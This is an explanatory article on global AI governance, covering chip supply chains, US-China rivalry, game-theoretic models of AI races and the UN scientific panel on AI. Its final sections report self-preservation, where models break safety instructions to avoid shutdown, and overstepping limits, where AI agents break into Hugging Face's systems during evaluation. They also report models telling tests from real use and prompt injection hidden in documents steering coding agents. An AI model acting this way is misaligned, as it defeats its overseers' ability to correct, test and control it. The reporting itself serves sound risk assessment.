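# Global AI governance: how AI safety, security, standards and economic rivalry between states are linked

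## What has to be coordinated and why the parts are linked

Global AI governance is the rules, standards, institutions and informal understandings that states, companies and international organisations use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence across borders. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, but people almost everywhere use them, and a model with a dangerous ability can do harm far from where it was built. Governments therefore have reasons to agree on tests, limits and warnings. But they are also competing over the technology for income and military advantage, and they often see each other's precautions as trade barriers.

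### The fields involved

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems, whether caused by malfunction, loss of human control or misuse. Some writers define it more broadly. In *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, Sengupta (2026) includes harm to democratic institutions and society at large, and reserves the term "AI governance" for the norms and institutions through which societies shape the technology as a whole.

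International security means preventing war, attack and coercion between states. AI affects it through weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence work, and it overlaps with safety. If a model helps someone break into a power station's computers, that is misuse when the intruder is a criminal and an attack when the intruder works for a foreign government. In November 2023 Britain founded the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. In February 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, which Sengupta reads as a turn towards narrower priorities. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose between the two when a Chinese official uses it to speak about AI risk.

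A technical standard is a published, agreed specification of how to make, manage or test a product or process. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A standard turns a principle that nobody can audit directly, such as "AI should be transparent", into documents, measurements and thresholds that an auditor can check. Checking whether a product or process meets the standard is called conformity assessment, and either the maker or a third party can do it.

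Geo-economics is the use of trade, investment, technology and supply chains to gain power over other states. The term goes back to the strategist Edward Luttwak's 1990 essay *From Geopolitics to Geo-Economics*. As the Cold War was ending, Luttwak thought that states would remain rivals but would use capital instead of firepower and seek markets instead of military bases, while many others expected commerce to replace the rivalry. His logic matters for AI because it changes how a state counts its gains. In ordinary trade, both sides can be content if both come out richer. A government that follows Luttwak's logic also considers whether the other side gained more, and may turn down a profitable sale for that reason.

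Finally, internet governance consists of the rules, technical standards and bodies used to run the internet across borders. Much of it is multistakeholder, meaning that governments, companies, engineers and civil society decide together. The alternative is multilateral governance, in which only governments decide. AI services reach most of their users over the internet, and the dispute over who should take part in decisions has spread to AI.

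### Who holds the supply chain

An AI model depends on a long chain of suppliers, and some layers of the chain have far fewer suppliers than others. The machines that make chips are at the bottom. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Its position is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a step in the chain with so few suppliers that a state can cut others off from it.

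American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, by then a second-tier chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". China has its own chokepoint in the refining of rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronic parts. The United States has responded to this mutual dependence with Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,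 2026) reports that the initiative had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, with the Netherlands among the new ones, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement.

The chips run in data centres. Tanner and colleagues cite the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which found that about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, leaving roughly 10% for all other countries. These figures do not show who uses the machines, since a company can rent computing power, or compute, in a country where it owns no chips.

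The leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service or its partners, are American, while the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese. As long as the gap in capability between them stays as small as it is now, restricting a closed model limits access to its capabilities only for a short time, until a comparable model is free to download.

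The last layer is applications, the products that hospitals, banks and schools buy. Thousands of firms in many countries make them, and no state can close off this layer. Most governments deal with AI here, as buyers and regulators of products whose main component comes from abroad.

### One model on its way to a hospital

Suppose a company in California has trained a new frontier model, and a teaching hospital in Nairobi wants to use it to summarise patient records and suggest diagnoses. Most of the procedures in this hypothetical example exist.

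The developer first tests whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping someone make a pathogen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British institute, has agreements with five large developers to run such evaluations before release. If the testers find that the model gives too much information about pathogens, the developer may train it to refuse questions on the subject. This safety decision would make the product less useful to the hospital's infectious-disease ward, whose doctors ask about pathogens all day, and so reduce sales. The test report would also be sensitive because it describes what an attacker could do with the model, and American officials would hesitate to show it to foreign testers. Since few other procedures for such tests exist, the next committee that drafts a testing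 standard would probably start from the one used here.

Security officials then want to examine the model. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, with the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in the lead. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether the model belongs in a "covered" category, and that its connection to the existing safety evaluations is unclear. The review may therefore produce no safety findings. The process for choosing covered models is classified, so standards bodies cannot build on it and Kenyan regulators cannot check it. A wait of up to 30 days also gives competitors time to catch up, although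 the developer can keep improving the model in the meantime. Some foreign customers who plan to use the model on patient records will also wonder what the National Security Agency learned about it during the review.

Kenya's health ministry, meanwhile, asks for proof of quality. Suppose it lacks the staff to write its own requirements and accepts a certificate of conformity with a standard that European regulators use. Companies that already sell in Europe have the paperwork ready, while a Chinese or Indian competitor has to pay for it, so a decision about patient safety also affects competition in the market. The certificate may also cover less than the ministry supposes, because a model can fully meet a standard for risk management and record-keeping even if nobody has tested it in Swahili. Sengupta reports a wider concern that shared benchmarks miss such linguistic and cultural differences.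 A thorough assessor would want to see the model's internal logs and test results, but the security officials may not want a foreign auditor to have either.

The last step is export clearance. Export controls require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries or buyers. If the hospital must keep patient data in Kenya, the model has to run on chips in a Kenyan data centre, and American officials may ask who else rents space there. Governments can also withhold the model itself. In July 2026, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models damaged Washington's own hopes of exporting American AI. If the United States refuses the licence for Nairobi, the hospital can download a Chinese open-weight model the same day. Its developer cannot recall that copy if a flaw turns up later, so a refusal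 on security grounds may leave patients less safe. The hospital's engineers will learn Chinese tools and documentation, and the ministry will have a reason to accept Chinese test methods next time.

AI safety, security, standards and economic rivalry become more closely linked as models become more capable and more general, because doctors, hackers and armies can then all use the same trained model. The links are weaker for specialised products such as software that schedules operating theatres, which raises few security questions and will probably be traded across borders like other software.

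### What the main powers want

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI and sell the technology. Thirty-four other countries signed its June 2026 statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, and Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. President Trump spoke about global rules for AI on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. He called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", using his abbreviation for "super intelligence", as he calls AI. He also vowed to block "globalist regulation", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at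 APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

China wants its AI in wide use, fewer barriers to technology, and a larger part in writing the rules. *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), delivered to the same audience, presented AI as an engine of growth and called for it to be widely applied and for data to flow more easily across borders. Xi raised the risks in his separate meeting with Trump that afternoon, where he urged the two countries to coordinate more closely, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026). In September he had told Trump that they should draw on their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", as Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reported. Because American chip controls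 are in force, that is partly a request to loosen them.

Bessent reported a more definite result. He said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". Yang and Wang's account includes the general line about human control but no military clause. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent may be right that the military agreement can be kept separate from economic competition, since a rule about who orders an attack would not lose either side any sales. Shared model tests and common standards would be harder to separate from it, because they directly affect who can sell what. The speeches at APEC did not bind anyone else either, because APEC works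 by consensus and voluntary commitments.

The European Union wants common AI rules based on science. At the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, its representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU's AI Act is the most developed AI law in any big market, but the EU has postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. It joined Pax Silica in June, which suggests it is concerned about supplies as well as rules.

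States without frontier AI mostly want the means to take part. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN panel similarly describes a divide in who can influence AI's development, as well as in who has access to AI. Influencing its development takes infrastructure, skilled people and competent regulators. Washington and Beijing are both courting these states, many of which have good reason to take chips from one and models from the other for as long as they can.

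### From the OECD principles to the institutions of 2026

No single body is in charge of global AI governance. By October 2023, the research group Global Partners Digital had counted more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance, nearly a quarter of them in the UN system, according to Sengupta. Scholars call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with none in charge of the others. The summits that began at Bletchley Park shifted their focus away from safety over time, and their official titles changed to reflect this.

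- **2019:** The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, and the G20 endorsed them.
- **2021:** The member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI.
- **2023:** The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. In November Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
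- **2024:** The AI Seoul Summit in May added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and launched a network of AI safety institutes. Later in the year the Council of Europe opened the first legally binding treaty on AI for signature.
- **2025:** France hosted the AI Action Summit in February. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In December the network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name in favour of "measurement, evaluation and science".
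- **2026:** India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February, and 92 countries and international organisations signed its declaration. In July all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

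## Working out what kind of cooperation problem each issue poses

States fail to cooperate on AI for different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. Inspectors help when each state is tempted to break a promise, but they do little when states disagree only about whose technical standard to use. Negotiators therefore have to work out why states have not already solved a problem before proposing a treaty or a committee. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has three simple games that cover most cases.

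### Three games

Suppose two states are developing frontier models, and each must choose at the same time between care, meaning slower development with full testing, and haste. Each state's payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for that state. If both are careful, each gets 3. If only one is hasty, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the careful state gets 1. If both are hasty, neither gains a lead, both lose the benefit of testing, and each gets 2.

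Haste gives a state 4 instead of 3 if the other state is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the other state is hasty. This is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state chooses haste whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. Trust does not solve the problem, because a state that is certain its rival will be careful still gains from haste. A penalty for haste would solve it if the penalty lowered the hasty state's payoff by more than 1 and someone could detect the haste.

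Now suppose that haste by either state leads to an accident that costs both of them 2.

| State A | State B | Payoffs without the accident | Payoffs with the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Hasty | Careful | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Careful | Hasty | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Haste against a careful rival now gives only 2, so two careful states have no reason to change. Two hasty states don't either, since a state that became careful alone would drop from 0 to −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The outcome depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, care gives it 4q − 1 on average and haste gives 2q, so care is better when q is above one half. More generally, if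 the accident lowers each state's payoff by d, care is better when q is above 1/d. When d is 1 or less, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

In the third game, two states, A and B, each have their own standard for testing models. If both adopt A's standard, A gets a payoff of 3 and B gets 2. If both adopt B's, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If each keeps its own, developers have to test their models twice and both states get 0. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. The states may argue for years about which standard to adopt, but once they have settled on one, neither wants to cheat, because its payoff would fall to 0.

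*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how language models behave in such games, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt and standard-setting to coordination games like the third. These matches are a sensible first guess, but an issue can move from one game to another when governments change what they value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a state's security as its own capability minus some fraction of its rival's. If each state in the stag hunt similarly subtracts a fraction f of the other's payoff from its own, mutual care is worth 3 − 3f and haste against a careful rival is worth 2 + f. When f is above one quarter, haste is the better choice and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that follows Luttwak's geo-economic logic can therefore turn a problem of trust into a problem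 of enforcement, even if the danger of an accident has not changed.

### What formal models of an AI race find

The payoffs above are invented, but formal race models derive payoffs from assumptions about how a race works. The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

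If no team knows anyone's capability, the n teams settle on a safety level of μ/(en), or on full safety if that number is above 1. With full enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the chance to zero, which also shows how stylised the model is. More surprisingly, information can increase the danger. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

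Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival can respond. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot adjust afterwards. States can change course, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them, although Fudenberg and Koh model firms and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

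*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a condition for how bad an accident must be before restraint becomes stable. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that builds it first gets A, the other gets B, and a country that develops carefully against a hasty rival wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country is hasty, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter, the left side is 2, so a shared loss above 2 turns the race into a coordination game like the stag hunt.

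Abraham and colleagues also model the countries as choosing again in every round until AGI arrives. The threat of retaliation can then keep countries careful, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. This suggests that agreements become harder to keep as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

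Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in almost every field. Each of two states either pauses, which they assume removes the risk, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome depends on the ratio of how bad losing control would be to how good a safe victory would be. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that both race if this ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a joint pause is stable but needs trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other does not. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake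 it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, and that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and the institutions created since 2023. These show concern, but not how a government would weigh that concern against losing its lead. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

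Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite result: in a winner-takes-all race already under way, the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone. The table above illustrates this on a small scale. Against a hasty rival, care gives −1 and haste gives 0, and this difference stays the same however large the accident is, because both states suffer it either way. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. He therefore expects warnings, and even smaller disasters, to have little effect, and proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's prize.

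The disagreement is over two of Tan's assumptions, that second place is worth almost nothing and that a state cannot lower the shared risk by holding back. With open-weight models close behind the leaders, second place is still worth a good deal today, though it would be worth much less if the first very capable system could quickly improve itself. If a second hasty developer adds danger of its own, holding back does lower the shared risk, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out completely when a state compares racing with holding back.

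In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a race game chose unsafe development more often. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, and two who were always unsafe could expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so unsafe play was worse for both once the risk of disaster passed about 13%. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but the result fits the worry that the trailing state will be harder to persuade.

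### The security dilemma

Two states can also end up in an arms race that neither wants. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this as the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes another less safe. The other state then arms as well, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Abraham and colleagues note that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI is a difficult case because the same model that finds flaws in a country's own power-station software, so that engineers can repair them, can find those flaws in a rival's.

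The United States and China may be in a stag hunt while each fears that the other has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Washington may restrict chips to keep its lead, Beijing may build its own chip industry so that nobody can cut off its supply, and each can read the other's policy as preparation for a conflict. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt.

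### Safety as a global public good

A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that does not run out as more people use it. Protection from a runaway AI system would be one, since it would benefit every country, including those that had not helped provide it. States therefore tend to provide too little of such goods and hope that others will do more.

Economists distinguish public goods by how individual contributions combine. With a flood wall, the lowest section determines how well everyone behind it is protected, and some AI risks work in nearly the same way. If three developers' models carry independent yearly risks of catastrophe of 1%, 1% and 10%, the combined risk is about 11.8%. Halving the risks from both careful developers would reduce the total only to 10.9%, while halving the careless developer's risk would reduce it to 6.9%.

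Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines the cooperation problem among competing laboratories, assuming that a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the prospects of all. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a published scenario, not estimates. A more useful result is that if one laboratory slows to the common pace on its own, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies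 signed in September 2026, does not slow the race in Gan's model because it does not limit speed.

The least careful actor matters most where AI models are very capable and the harm crosses borders. In those cases, a rich country may gain more by paying for another country's testing than by adding to its own. In research, the best contributor can matter more than the worst, because a safety technique that one laboratory discovers and publishes can help everyone. Many harms also stay local, as when a Nairobi hospital's model misreads symptoms described in Swahili and only its patients suffer.

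### Whether talk of a race creates one

This analysis assumes that a race exists. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warns that describing AI as a race is risky because it can encourage developers to cut corners. The stag hunt shows one way this could happen. If officials keep hearing that the other side will never hold back, their estimate of q, the probability that it will, falls below the threshold at which care is the better choice, and they choose haste. The other side sees this and does the same, although both would have preferred mutual care.

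Some people who talk about an AI race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

One defence of describing AI development as a race is that rivals really are competing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the language reflects real changes in strategy, such as China's declared aim of global leadership. Roussel and colleagues cite a critic of the moratorium who pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Such spending is good evidence that a rival is moving fast, and it would continue even if politicians stopped talking about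 a race. But it does not show that the rival would refuse a limit that bound both sides, because states invest heavily in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

The White House has sent mixed signals about working with China on AI safety, which would have given an official in Beijing little help in estimating q. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the new US-Chinese channel on AI safety, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November. Within a week of agreeing to the dialogue in September, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

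### Matching the remedy to the problem

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argue that states deliberately design institutions to fit the problems they face. They distinguish enforcement problems, where a state gains by cheating, from distribution problems, where several agreements are possible and states prefer different ones. They also distinguish uncertainty about what other states are doing, about the facts, and about what other states want. Technical standards are their example of an area with no enforcement problem. Where states gain by cheating, they expect smaller memberships, more central monitoring and links to other issues, so that a state that cheats on one issue loses something on another. Linking also has drawbacks, since one state can hold up the whole package and a failure on one issue can spread to the rest.

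A negotiator can ask whether a state would comply with a rule if it were certain that all the others would. If it would still break the rule, the problem is enforcement. If it would comply, the problem is trust. If it would comply with any of several rules but prefers its own, the problem is distribution. A single agreement often poses more than one of these problems. For example, a rule might require developers to test whether a model helps people make pathogens. States may first disagree about how much help models give, then about which test to use. Once others run the test, a state may have little reason to skip it, because an epidemic would reach it too. But if the rule also delays every release by six months, states may be tempted to cheat.

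The remedies in the table draw on Koremenos and colleagues. Side payments are benefits offered in return for agreement, as when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. A focal standard is one that stands out enough for each state to expect the others to choose it. Sanctions work only if the states meant to impose them have a reason to do so.

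| Why states do not cooperate | Example in AI | Remedy | Sign of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about the danger | How much a model helps someone make a pathogen | Shared information, for instance from joint research or a scientific panel | States accept the findings and still do nothing |
| Each prefers its own standard, but all want a common one | Which test method to use | A focal standard, with side payments to states that give up their own | States adopt the standard and then ignore it |
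| Each would be careful if it trusted the others | Full testing before release | Monitoring that lets each state see the others' care | A state skips tests although it can see that others run them |
| Each gains from haste whatever the others do | A limit on the speed of development | Monitoring, with sanctions that cost more than haste gains | States comply even when nobody is checking |
| The least careful actor cannot afford to do better | A developer in a country with few skilled testers | Side payments in money, training or computing power | The money arrives and testing does not improve |

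## Establishing shared facts about AI risks

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may see themselves as playing different games. In the stag hunt described above, a state does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 1/d, where d is the harm an accident would do to it. If the United States puts d at 4, that chance only has to be above one in four. If China puts d at 1, no chance is high enough, so it sees a prisoner's dilemma and rushes.

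An international scientific assessment is meant to bring such estimates closer together. The scientists who write one usually review existing research rather than run their own experiments. They judge how strong the evidence is and set out what it supports, so that governments with opposed interests can start from the same facts. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report now play a similar role for AI. The panel has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio also leads the report, which came out of the Bletchley summit.

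### From the mandate to the summary

The General Assembly limited the UN scientific panel's mandate to non-military AI and asked for annual reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The panel has therefore left out both autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological misuse involving armed forces. Governments that worry mainly about a rival's army will find little on that subject in the panel's work.

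An open call for experts to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, at most two of any nationality, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's account of the meeting, so 72 of the 193 members did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue, the UN forum that receives its reports, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian expert's links with state institutions. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia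 voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members serve in a personal capacity.

The organisers then divide the subject into chapters. The IPCC's member governments approve the outline before the authors start, so they influence the questions the report addresses as well as its summary. The UN panel sorted its findings into seven domains, from the science of AI to its management and governance.

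Review takes up much of the time needed to produce a scientific assessment. For the IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments from experts and governments. The UN panel on AI had about three months between its first meeting and its first report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It postponed wider consultation with outside experts.

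Many officials read only a report's summary, so its wording matters most politically. IPCC delegates approve the summary line by line, while the authors in the room can refuse changes that contradict the chapters. Accepting every sentence makes it harder for a government to disown the result, but the process also lets governments remove material that embarrasses them. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the full report. Approval also doesn't bind a government permanently. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

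The UN panel has no such step, and governments argued over that when they designed it. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated for the developing countries. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the panel's working rules open.

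| Step | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution on non-military AI | Request from governments at Bletchley, for general-purpose AI | Member governments' decisions, for climate change |
| Experts | Secretary-General proposes 40, Assembly appoints them for three years | Over 100 experts; 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | Governments and observer organisations nominate, an elected bureau selects |
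| Review | Discussion among members, with outside consultation to follow | Advisers and outside experts comment | Experts and governments comment on successive drafts |
| Final word on the summary | The panel | The writers | Governments, line by line, with the authors' agreement |
| Frequency | Yearly, plus short briefs | About yearly, plus short updates | Every six to seven years |

Countries choose the advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the report states that the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). This independence makes unwelcome findings easier to publish, but also easier for governments to ignore.

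### What the two AI reports found

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compiled published test results up to that spring. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel also reported that models could reproduce known software flaws in 83.1% of the 1,507 tasks on a cybersecurity test, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Defenders benefited from the same skill. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

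Controls had not kept up, and the panel found no reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and attackers who hid commands in documents could make widely used coding agents carry them out in up to 84% of attempts. Developers set their own risk thresholds, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes and standards, but found that people rarely measure whether these work.

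Bengio and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in February. They found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025. But models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good test results before release were weaker evidence that they would behave safely afterwards.

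Bengio leads both projects, and the panel cites the Safety Report for several central judgments, so a negotiator should not count their agreement as two separate confirmations. One of these judgments is that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which they can act before the evidence is clear or wait for it and perhaps act too late.

The panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but acknowledged that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It also found conflicting evidence on jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The uncertainty about biological weapons is the more serious problem for negotiators, because it is hard to justify a common testing rule to a sceptical government without an estimate of the harm the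 rule would prevent.

### Advice, timing and company data

The UN panel's mandate bars it from telling governments what to do. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reported that Bengio has defended this restriction, arguing that recommendations would compromise the panel's ability to provide evidence. If the panel recommended licensing frontier models, for example, Washington could dismiss its measurements along with its advice. Critics reply that withholding recommendations also favours some interests. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the panel with identifying concentrated control over AI but faults it for recommending no reform that would redistribute that control.

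The panel has not kept strictly to its rule. It called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option" and wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. A stricter method is to make every policy statement conditional on a government's aims. For a government that wants to reduce a given risk, the panel would report which measures have worked, how well and where. This would still give ministries evidence they can use, while leaving the choice of aims to governments.

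AI is developing too fast for the IPCC's timetable to be usable. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows three to eight times between annual reports. Over a six-year cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate. Before the UN created its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed working group reports every six months, with extra ones on urgent topics. It also suggested letting a council review the annual report and add footnotes, a much weaker power than line-by-line approval.

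The UN panel instead adds thematic briefs to its annual report. It published the first on 21 September 2026, less than three months after the preliminary report, about AI agents that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. Briefs come out faster, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version. The safest approach is probably to update measurements such as test scores every few months and leave contested judgments, such as the chance of losing control, to the annual report.

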